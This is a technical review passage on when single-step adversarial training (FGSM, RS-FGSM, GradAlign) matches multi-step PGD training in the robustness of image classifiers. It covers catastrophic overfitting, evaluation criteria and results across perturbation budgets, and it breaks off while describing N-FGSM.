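# When single-step adversarial training matches multi-step training

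## How single-step and multi-step adversarial training work, and what counts as a match

Adversarial training makes an image classifier more robust to small, deliberate changes in its input. An algorithm first alters each training image to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered image with its correct label. Finding these alterations takes most of the computation. Single-step adversarial training, also called fast adversarial training, uses one gradient calculation per batch of images to find them, while multi-step training uses several, usually 7 or 10. Published results disagree about when single-step training gives as much robustness as multi-step training, partly because the criteria for a match differ.

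### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but in a way that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this effect to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the output raises it by εmn. This total grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so moving each by 8/255 of its range can shift the unit's output as much as moving about 96 values of average weight across their full range.

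The usual limit on the attacker applies to each value separately. Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. No entry of δ may exceed the perturbation budget ε in size, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The most common budget is 8/255 on small images, and researchers often use 2/255 or 4/255 on large photographs. The allowed perturbations form a box in thousands of dimensions, and a corner of the box is a perturbation that changes every value by exactly ε. Robustness inside such a box is a standard measure, and the whole dispute about single-step training uses it, though Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) remark in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that it is not the end goal of secure machine learning.

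Most of the experiments draw on five public image collections:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, spread over 100 classes.
- SVHN has digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, also at 32 by 32 pixels.
- Tiny-ImageNet has images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.
- ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually take them in at around 224 by 224 pixels.

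### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its label, and L is the loss, which is higher when the network's answer is worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of x that gives the highest loss for the current weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which changes the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data.

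Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, connects the two parts. For a smooth loss, the gradient with respect to the weights, taken at the worst perturbation, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Training can therefore find the perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary step on the altered image. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for real networks, because the loss is not smooth everywhere and the worst perturbation is only approximately known, but in their experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

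Finding δ exactly is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, so every practical method approximates it.

### The update rules

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses a single gradient:

1. Compute g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's values.
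2. Set δ = ε · sign(g).

Each input value moves up or down by the full budget, depending only on the sign of its gradient. The result is a corner of the box allowed by the budget, unless a gradient entry is zero.

RS-FGSM, the version with a random start, comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*:

1. Draw a starting perturbation η, with every entry uniform between −ε and ε.
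2. Compute g = ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y), the gradient at the shifted image.
3. Set δ = clip(η + α · sign(g), −ε, ε), where clipping pulls any entry outside the budget back to its edge.

Wong and colleagues recommend a step size α of 1.25ε, which is 10/255 when the budget ε is 8/255. With this step size, the final perturbation can lie inside the box as well as at its corners.

Projected gradient descent with k steps (PGD-k) repeats a smaller step and computes a new gradient each time:

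1. Start from a random δ₀ inside the box. (Some versions start from zero.)
2. For t = 0, …, k − 1, set δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δₜ, y)), −ε, ε).
3. Use δₖ.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The steps can cover 14/255 in total, which is enough to reach any corner of the box from its centre and still leaves room to change direction. In practice, a further clip keeps the altered image within the valid range of pixel values, and the optimiser then updates the weights on that image.

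PGD does not guarantee the true maximum either, but experiments suggest it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. An isolated point with much higher loss could still exist, but gradient methods would have trouble finding it. This is the main reason multi-step training serves as the reference for single-step training.

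### Why one step can be enough, and why it can miss

FGSM treats the loss as linear in the input. If the gradient g is the same everywhere in the box, the loss at x + δ is the loss at x plus g · δ. In that case FGSM finds the maximum loss in the box, because it moves every input value to its limit in the direction of its gradient, which makes g · δ as large as possible.

FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget if each input value's gradient keeps its sign throughout the box, even when the loss is not linear. Logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, meets this condition. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% under FGSM at a budget of 0.25.

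In a deep network the signs can change inside the box. An image with a single pixel value is enough to show the consequence. Let d be the change to that value, and suppose the loss rises by

$$L(d) = d - \frac{d^2}{10}.$$

The slope is 1 − d/5, which is positive below d = 5 and negative above it. Starting from d = 0, the attacks give:

| Budget | One full step | PGD with step 2 | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
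| 2 | d = 2, gain 1.6 | d = 2, gain 1.6 | d = 2, gain 1.6 |
| 8 | d = 8, gain 1.6 | d = 4 or 6, gain 2.4 | d = 5, gain 2.5 |

At budget 2 the loss curves, but its slope has not changed sign, so a single step finds the largest loss within the budget. At budget 8 the single step jumps over the peak and lands on d = 8, where the gain is 8 − 6.4 = 1.6, the same as at budget 2. PGD moves from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, meets a negative slope at 6, and then alternates between 4 and 6, with a gain of 2.4 at either point. With a random start, the single step's result depends on the starting point. If the step size is 10, a start at −4 lands on 6 and gains 2.4, while a start at 0 overshoots and is clipped to 8.

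The outcome therefore depends on the size of the budget relative to how fast the loss curves. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets, the loss of real networks was often linear enough for FGSM to land close to PGD's solution, which made FGSM a reasonable attack to train against. At large budgets, the FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured linearity with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. The cosine is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the two gradients are almost at right angles.

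### Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting

The loss curve in the toy example stays fixed, but training changes a network's loss, and the attack depends on that loss. Tramèr and colleagues showed that single-step training can therefore reach a low training loss in two ways. The network can become robust throughout the box, or its loss can become so curved near each image that the single step lands on a harmless point while damaging points remain elsewhere. In the toy example, the second outcome means lowering the curve at d = 8 and leaving the hump at d = 5.

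Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden switch from some real robustness to this second state. Wong and colleagues coined the term for runs in which accuracy against PGD dropped to 0% within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). In a CIFAR-10 run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the switch came around epoch 23. Accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the single-step attack had been nearly as strong as PGD.

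In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved checkpoints every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. In a second set of checkpoints, saved every 100 batches, accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly, rose from 73% to 80%. Someone watching only the training loss and clean accuracy would therefore think the run was going well.

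The damaging inputs in a collapsed network often lie at intermediate distances, much like the hump in the toy example. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked such a network with single steps of different sizes. It still resisted a step of 6/255, but its accuracy fell sharply at 2/255. Wong and colleagues had found something similar with PGD. Its perturbations tended to lie between the centre and the edge of the box on a collapsed network, but sat near the edge on a healthy one.

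Robust overfitting is slower and can occur even with a strong training attack. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that if multi-step training runs long enough, robustness keeps improving on the training images but declines on the test images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 56.8% at the best checkpoint to 48.6% at the end of training. It fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100.

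Running PGD on the training images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. A network with catastrophic overfitting fails on these images as well as on new ones, because it never learned to resist attacks stronger than the single step. A network with robust overfitting does well on the training images but worse on new ones, even against the attack used in training.

Robust overfitting can occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with RS-FGSM on a long schedule, the recommended step size of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 prevented this, but robust overfitting still occurred. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) also reports robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting on a long schedule, using N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds stronger noise and omits the clip. The two may still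 share a cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes both to the network forgetting features that several classes have in common.

### What counts as a match

Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack, depends on much more than the attack used in training. Single-step training matches multi-step training in a given setting if four conditions hold:

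- Both models use the same network, the same data and the same training recipe, including the learning-rate schedule, data augmentation and any averaging of weights.
- The same rule picks the final checkpoint of each, without looking at the test images.
- Both face the same strong test attack at the same budget.
- The single-step model's robust accuracy falls short by less than a margin fixed before the results are in.

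Pan and Yao (2026) come close to this standard in *FastAT Benchmark*. They reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase, using identical networks and no outside data. They trained each method three times with different random seeds, for 100 epochs per run, and kept the checkpoint from each run with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out training images.

Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last could create an eight-point gap on CIFAR-10 between equally robust methods, based on the figures from Rice and colleagues. Picking the best checkpoint by its test score would also be unfair, because it lets the test images influence which model is chosen. It is also unnecessary, since Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to choose a checkpoint with 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best one on the test set.

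The usual test attacks are PGD-50-10 (50 steps with ten random restarts) and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They are preferred because weaker attacks can fail merely because of gradient masking, where gradients no longer point to the damaging inputs.

The most common omission in published comparisons is the margin, meaning the largest shortfall that still counts as a match. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods "match or surpass" multi-step training, but they do not give a margin. On CIFAR-10, their best multi-step model reached 50.49% under AutoAttack, and LIET, a single-step method that removes label information during training, reached 49.99%. This 0.50-point gap counts as a match if the margin is one point, but not if it is a quarter of a point.

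A margin of one percentage point is sensible on CIFAR-10. The test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point, and a few runs aren't precise enough to support a much tighter margin. On Tiny-ImageNet, the best robust accuracies are near 20%, so one point is a twentieth of the model's robust accuracy and a smaller margin would be fairer.

A match in this sense also doesn't imply similar clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, LIET came within 0.3 points of the best multi-step model under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was only 50.5%, compared with 57.6% for the multi-step model.

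### Equal length or equal computation

"The same training recipe" can mean equal training length, where both methods get the same number of epochs, as in Pan and Yao's benchmark, or equal computation, where both get the same number of passes through the network. A single-step update needs two forward-and-backward passes, one for the attack and one for the weights, while PGD-k needs k + 1. One epoch of PGD-7 therefore takes about as much computation as four single-step epochs.

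Comparing the methods by epochs and by training time can give opposite results. Wong and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD-7 needed 10 epochs, while the single-step method, RS-FGSM, needed 15. But each RS-FGSM epoch took 25 seconds instead of 105, so it reached the threshold in 6.3 minutes, compared with 17.5 for PGD-7. This comparison doesn't show which method would reach higher robust accuracy with more time.

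In another comparison in the same paper, the gap between two methods depends on whether they get equal epochs or equal computation. "Free" adversarial training uses each gradient twice, once for the attack and once for the weights, so one of its epochs takes half as much computation as an epoch of RS-FGSM. On ImageNet at 4/255, with 15 epochs each and the same accelerated schedule, free training reached 22.2% robust accuracy and RS-FGSM reached 30.2%. Wong and colleagues judged it fairer to give free training 30 epochs, which raised its robust accuracy to 27.1% and narrowed the gap from eight points to about three.

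If both methods get equal computation, single-step training can run for more epochs, but it may not benefit from them. Longer training makes robust overfitting more likely in either method, and in single-step training it also leaves more time for robustness to collapse.

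## The case that one gradient step is enough

Until 2020, most researchers regarded FGSM training as a failed defence. Much of the evidence came from ImageNet experiments. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained a large classifier on batches that were half clean images and half single-step adversarial examples. At a budget of 16/255, the classifier got 73.9% of new single-step examples right, close to its 77.6% on clean images. An iterative attack with the same budget cut its accuracy to 1.5%, hardly better than the 0.7% of a classifier with no adversarial training.

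This experiment doesn't show that using a single step caused the lack of robustness. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative examples and got no robustness, and they suspected that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues later got robustness from multi-step training on smaller images, but not from FGSM training at large budgets. They blamed the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to handle without becoming robust in general.

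Kurakin and colleagues had already seen a symptom of this, which they called label leaking. A network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on such examples than on clean images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the network can learn to recognise the step and infer the label from it.

By 2019, the belief also appeared in surveys. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes FGSM-trained classifiers as still vulnerable to iterative attacks, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the finding that these classifiers' apparent robustness came mainly from gradient masking.

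### A random start and a longer step

Wong and colleagues drew on "free" training, the method of *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). Free training moves the perturbation by full FGSM steps, yet the resulting networks resist PGD attacks. It also never resets the perturbation, so each new batch of images starts with the one from the previous batch. Wong and colleagues saw little reason why a perturbation computed for other images should be a good starting point, and guessed that it helped simply because it wasn't zero.

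They tested this on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 with PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. Each full run lasted 30 epochs and used two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training: lower-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises steadily to a maximum and then falls back to zero. The results are averages over three random seeds, with PGD-50-10 as the test attack:

| FGSM training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
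|---|---|---|
| Zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Zero start, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Start from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step 16/255, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |

Either kind of non-zero start was enough to turn a useless defence into a working one. A step of 8/255 from a random point often ends inside the box of allowed perturbations, so Wong and colleagues lengthened it to 10/255, which raised robust accuracy by two percentage points. A step of 16/255 reaches the far edge of the box from any starting point, so after clipping, every input value has moved by exactly 8/255, as in plain FGSM, and the robustness disappears again.

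The recommended step size is close to the sizes that make training fail. When Wong and colleagues varied the step size from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy increased with step size up to 10/255, but steps above 11/255 led to catastrophic overfitting. Stopping a run before it collapses preserves some robustness, but clean accuracy is then about 13 points lower than in the best run.

Tramèr and colleagues had already used a random start in 2017, moving each input value by half the budget in a random direction and then by the other half along the sign of the gradient. Each value ends up either unchanged or at the edge of the budget. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, using ten seeds for each. The older version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so its success depended heavily on the seed.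 Drawing the start uniformly from the whole box raised the average to 72.9%. Doubling the gradient step as well raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

### Exact verification on MNIST

An attack that finds no adversarial example doesn't prove that a network is robust, because it may have missed one. This is a particular worry with FGSM-trained networks, which typically fail through gradient masking, and this can hide adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks such as PGD. Wong and colleagues therefore added a test that determines whether an adversarial example exists, using a network small enough to make this possible.

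The method comes from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. It expresses the whole network and the perturbation budget as linear constraints, some of them on variables that can only be 0 or 1. The budget is easy to express, since it only sets an upper and a lower limit for each pixel. The difficult part is the ReLU, a unit that outputs y = max(x, 0). If its input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, these constraints describe it exactly:

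$$y \ge x,\qquad y \ge 0,\qquad y \le x - l(1-a),\qquad y \le u\,a,\qquad a \in \{0,1\}$$

The constraints force y to equal x when a = 1 and to equal 0 when a = 0. A solver then searches for an allowed image for which the network scores a wrong class higher than the correct one. Any such image is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust at that point against every attack within the budget. The proof doesn't depend on gradients, so gradient masking can't affect the result.

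Wong and colleagues trained the same small network with RS-FGSM and with PGD-40, both at a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD test at 0.1 | Verified at 0.1 | PGD test at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |
| PGD-40 | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |

The verified accuracies differ by 0.1 points, or about ten of the 10,000 test images. This is the clearest match in the paper. Both verified accuracies are somewhat lower than the accuracies under PGD, so PGD overestimated robustness, but by no more for the RS-FGSM network than for the other network.

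However, the proof covers only a third of the 0.3 budget used in training. At the full budget, the problem became too large to solve, because each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative adds a 0-or-1 variable. PGD is the only test at that budget, and RS-FGSM trails by 1.13 points on it, just outside a one-point margin.

MNIST is also an unusually easy case. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) still reports catastrophic overfitting on MNIST when the single-step method ran for 50 epochs.

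### The argument that training attacks can be weak

Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders need strong attacks for testing but not for training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier FGSM training failed because its examples covered too little of the box. Plain FGSM produces only corners, so the network learns to resist only corners.
2. A random start with a moderate step also produces examples inside the box, which prevents the failure.
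3. The resulting networks resist PGD as well as PGD-trained networks do.
4. FGSM is still a much weaker attack than PGD.

If all four are true, a rough approximation to the worst perturbation is good enough for training.

A network can learn from perturbations at the corners of the box alone, provided that the attack finds damaging ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed this by training a network with PGD-10 but moving every perturbation to a corner before the network saw it. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10. This result contradicts the idea that coverage matters, although that idea fits the two CIFAR-10 settings that ended at 0%, which both produced only corners.

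Randomness turned out to be unnecessary too. Using plain FGSM with a zero start and a shorter step of 7/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 45.35%, against 45.60% for RS-FGSM, with early stopping in both cases. They argue that the random start helps because it makes perturbations shorter on average, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. For a step size α between 0 and 2ε, they derive the root-mean-square change to each input value:

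$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

At the recommended step of 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. At a step of 2ε, it is exactly ε, the same as for plain FGSM, which is consistent with the collapse at 16/255.

Something besides perturbation length probably matters. In Tramèr and colleagues' random-start version, about half the input values should end up unchanged if the random directions are unrelated to the gradient. The typical change is then only 0.71ε, yet this version did far worse on MNIST than the one with longer perturbations. Coverage may matter more on MNIST, or perturbations may also be too short for the network to learn much from them.

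Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) offer another explanation in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*. They think the random start helps mainly because it lets the attack find damaging directions again after robust accuracy collapses. They measured robust accuracy every ten batches near the end of training, whereas earlier work had usually measured it once per epoch, and found that even a successful RS-FGSM run collapsed suddenly but recovered within a few batches.

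To test this, Li and colleagues removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped sharply. The network stayed robust on a long training schedule that had made RS-FGSM collapse permanently. This also suggests a limit to the argument for weak attacks, because the network still needed a strong attack when the single step stopped working.

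Whether FGSM is a weak attack also depends on the network under attack. FGSM is much weaker than PGD against a collapsed network, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found little difference before the collapse. Single-step training may therefore work because one step is nearly as strong as several while the loss stays close to linear. This explanation is narrower than the claim that training doesn't need strong attacks.

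### The match with PGD training

The remaining premise, that RS-FGSM networks resist PGD as well as PGD-trained networks do, is also the paper's main claim. The abstract calls RS-FGSM "as effective as" PGD-based training. The evidence on CIFAR-10 is a comparison of RS-FGSM's 46.06% accuracy under PGD attack with a published figure of 45.80% for PGD-7.

The published figure comes from Mądry and colleagues, who used a much wider network and a weaker test attack, with 20 steps and no restarts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both differences in a footnote. A weaker attack raises measured robustness and a wider network usually helps, so neither difference explains why the PGD-trained network scored so low. The training recipe is a more likely reason. When Wong and colleagues trained PGD-7 with their own accelerated recipe and the same network as RS-FGSM, it reached 50.69%, 4.6 points above RS-FGSM.

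The two methods didn't get equal training in this comparison. According to the paper's appendix, RS-FGSM ran for 30 epochs and PGD-7 for 40. The timings agree, since 68.8 minutes at about 105 seconds per epoch makes 39 epochs. The extra epochs might have accounted for some of the gap, but two later comparisons with the same type of network and PGD-50-10 make this unlikely as the main cause:

| Comparison | Epochs, RS-FGSM / PGD | RS-FGSM | PGD | Gap |
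|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, PGD-7 | 30 / 40 | 46.06% | 50.69% | 4.63 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, PGD-10 | 30 / 30 | 45.10% | 50.04% | 4.94 |
| Li and colleagues, PGD with early stopping | 30 / up to 100 | 46.14% | 51.74% | 5.60 |

With equal epochs, the gap was still about five points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy on only 1,000 test images, but they averaged over five seeds, and the gap is much larger than the variation between their runs. They also trained with PGD-2, which takes a second gradient step, and it reached 48.43%, closing about two-thirds of the gap.

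Training RS-FGSM for more epochs doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues tried it with 25 seeds on the 100-epoch schedule they used for PGD, and every run collapsed by the 70th epoch. In a more recent benchmark by Pan and Yao, RS-FGSM averaged 43.09% under AutoAttack, 7.4 points below the best multi-step model.

On CIFAR-100, with a wide network, Li and colleagues measured 27.50% robust accuracy for RS-FGSM and 26.60% for PGD. RS-FGSM therefore matched PGD on robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 6.2 points lower.

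### The results that hold up

Wong and colleagues showed that FGSM training can produce real robustness, contrary to earlier belief. Exact verification confirms this for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where networks are too large to verify, the best evidence is that RS-FGSM networks also withstand AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of their RS-FGSM networks from 45.10% to 42.80%, a typical drop for adversarially trained networks.

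*Fast is Better than Free* also makes a good case that RS-FGSM matches free training. With the accelerated recipe, free training reached 46.18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 0.12 points more than RS-FGSM. Free training took 21 minutes, compared with 12 for RS-FGSM, and its clean accuracy was 5.4 points lower. The ImageNet experiments compare RS-FGSM with free training and include no PGD-trained network. The paper therefore supports the claim in its title better than its claim about PGD.

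Most of the advertised speed-up came from the accelerated recipe and a smaller network. Wong and colleagues contrast their six minutes of training with 80 hours for the original PGD-7, but those two changes alone cut PGD-7's training time from about 4,966 minutes to 69, a factor of 72. Going from seven steps to one and from 40 epochs to 30 cut the time by a further factor of 5.7. The six minutes is also only the time to reach 45% robust accuracy, and no RS-FGSM run in these experiments reached PGD-7's 50.69%.

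Wong and colleagues' test for catastrophic overfitting is a lasting practical contribution and takes little compute. At the end of each epoch, they ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images and stopped training if robust accuracy had suddenly dropped. They didn't need to stop early with the recommended settings, but they trained all of their CIFAR-10 networks for the same perturbation budget, 8/255.

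## The case that the match ends as the perturbation budget grows

RS-FGSM's success on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is weak evidence about larger budgets, because the loss can curve more inside a larger perturbation box. Two studies trained the same network with the same recipe at a range of budgets. In both, plain FGSM and RS-FGSM stopped working altogether somewhere between 4/255 and 10/255, depending on the images. Methods that avoid this failure still trailed multi-step training, usually by more at larger budgets.

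### The 2020 sweep

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained PreAct ResNet-18 at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and from 1/255 to 12/255 on SVHN, in steps of 1/255, with five random seeds per setting. They trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN, except that Free training ran for about three times as many. They tested each network at the budget it was trained on, using PGD-50-10 on 1,000 test images. On SVHN, they raised the budget gradually from zero over the first five epochs, because otherwise a network could end up predicting the same class for every image.

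Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe all the methods as almost equally good at budgets up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. At larger budgets, the methods began to collapse one after another. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to 6/255. The random start in RS-FGSM only delayed the collapse, since that method worked up to 9/255 and then fell to 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.

The robust accuracies below come from final checkpoints, without early stopping:

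| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Free training | 45.90% | 0.00% | 43.16% | 18.50% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 42.08% | 24.04% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| PGD-2 + GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% | 47.02% | 31.26% |
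| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

On SVHN, all five networks trained with Free training predicted the same class for every image. Their 18.50% accuracy is the share of test images in that class, so it doesn't reflect real robustness.

At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the collapsed RS-FGSM networks even had higher clean accuracy than the PGD-10 networks, 72.18% against 60.28%.

### GradAlign

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced in the same paper, is a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear inside the box. It equals one minus the gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradients at an image x and at a random point x + η in the box:

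$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Training minimises the usual FGSM loss plus λΩ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty Ω. Reducing Ω requires the gradient of a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

The idea came from watching networks collapse. In the CIFAR-10 run that collapsed around epoch 23, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within that epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. On a clean image, most of the ReLU units attached to this filter were off, but a little random noise turned nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08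 to 0.71.

The same mechanism suggests why the budget matters. For a single-layer network with random weights and very many filters and image patches, Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that the cosine is at least

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1-\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-r^2/\varepsilon^2)\big]}\Big)$$

Here r is the response of a unit-length filter to an image patch, and the average is over random filters and patches. Noise switches a ReLU unit on or off only if it outweighs this response. When ε is small compared with typical responses, few units switch and the bound is close to 1. As ε grows, the bound falls towards 0.5. The theorem applies to untrained networks, so it helps to explain why FGSM training starts well, but not why the cosine later collapses.

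Larger budgets also needed a stronger penalty. On CIFAR-10, λ rose from 0.2 at 8/255 to 2.0 at 16/255, and on SVHN it rose from 2.5 at 8/255 to 3.16 at 12/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose these values using the test sets, which shouldn't influence the choice of model. This probably had little effect, since any λ between 0.25 and 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Any effect would favour GradAlign, so it can't explain why GradAlign does worse than PGD-10.

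### Collapse and the gap that remains

Because GradAlign is plain FGSM with a penalty, it allows a simple split of FGSM's shortfall. One part is the robustness that the collapse destroys and GradAlign restores. The other is the gap to PGD-10 that remains even though nothing has collapsed. In percentage points of robust accuracy, the table above gives:

| Setting | FGSM's total shortfall | Restored by GradAlign | Remaining gap | Remaining gap as a share of PGD-10's accuracy |
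|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.02 | 47.56 | 2.46 | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 33.24 | 28.88 | 4.36 | 13.1% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 52.04 | 42.04 | 10.00 | 19.2% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 38.32 | 24.04 | 14.28 | 37.3% |

Collapse accounts for most of the shortfall in every setting, so a single-step method must first prevent it. But the remaining gap is still well over one point in every setting, and it grows with the perturbation budget on both datasets.

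On SVHN at 12/255, even the 37% figure understates how far GradAlign falls behind PGD-10. A network that gives the same answer for every image scores 18.5%. GradAlign scores only 5.5 points above that, while PGD-10 scores 19.8 points above it.

Part of the remaining gap might come from the penalty itself, if it restricts the network too much. PGD-2 can be used to test this because it doesn't collapse at 8/255 and so doesn't need the penalty there. Adding the GradAlign penalty to PGD-2 lowered robust accuracy by 0.67 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on SVHN, which is within the variation between runs. At 8/255, the penalty therefore accounts for little of the gap on SVHN and perhaps a quarter of it on CIFAR-10.

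A second gradient step helps much more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. With GradAlign preventing collapse in both cases, going from one step to two closed about half of the gap to PGD-10 on SVHN at 12/255, but only about a fifth on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The remaining steps of PGD-10 evidently matter at these budgets.

### Early stopping

Early stopping is the remedy for collapse that takes the least compute, but it doesn't remove the gap either. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, RS-FGSM with early stopping reached 22.24%, while PGD-10 reached 30.65% under the same stopping rule. This 8.41-point gap is almost twice the one GradAlign leaves. It would be larger against PGD-10's final checkpoints, which averaged 33.24%.

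Early stopping works less well at large budgets partly because networks collapse sooner, so the last checkpoint before the collapse has had little training. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained the same type of network with plain FGSM for 30 epochs. At 8/255 the network collapsed about halfway through, but at 24/255 it had lost all its robustness by epoch 3. GradAlign avoids early stopping's cost in clean accuracy. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, its clean accuracy stayed close to PGD-10's.

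### N-FGSM

GradAlign's threefold slowdown uses up much of the saving that makes single-step training attractive. N-FGSM, the method of de Jorge and colleagues, avoids this cost. Its default version has three steps:

1. Draw noise η, with every entry uniform between −2ε and 2ε.
2. Compute g = ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y), the gradient at the noisy image.
3. Train on x + η + ε · sign(g), without clipping the result back to the budget.

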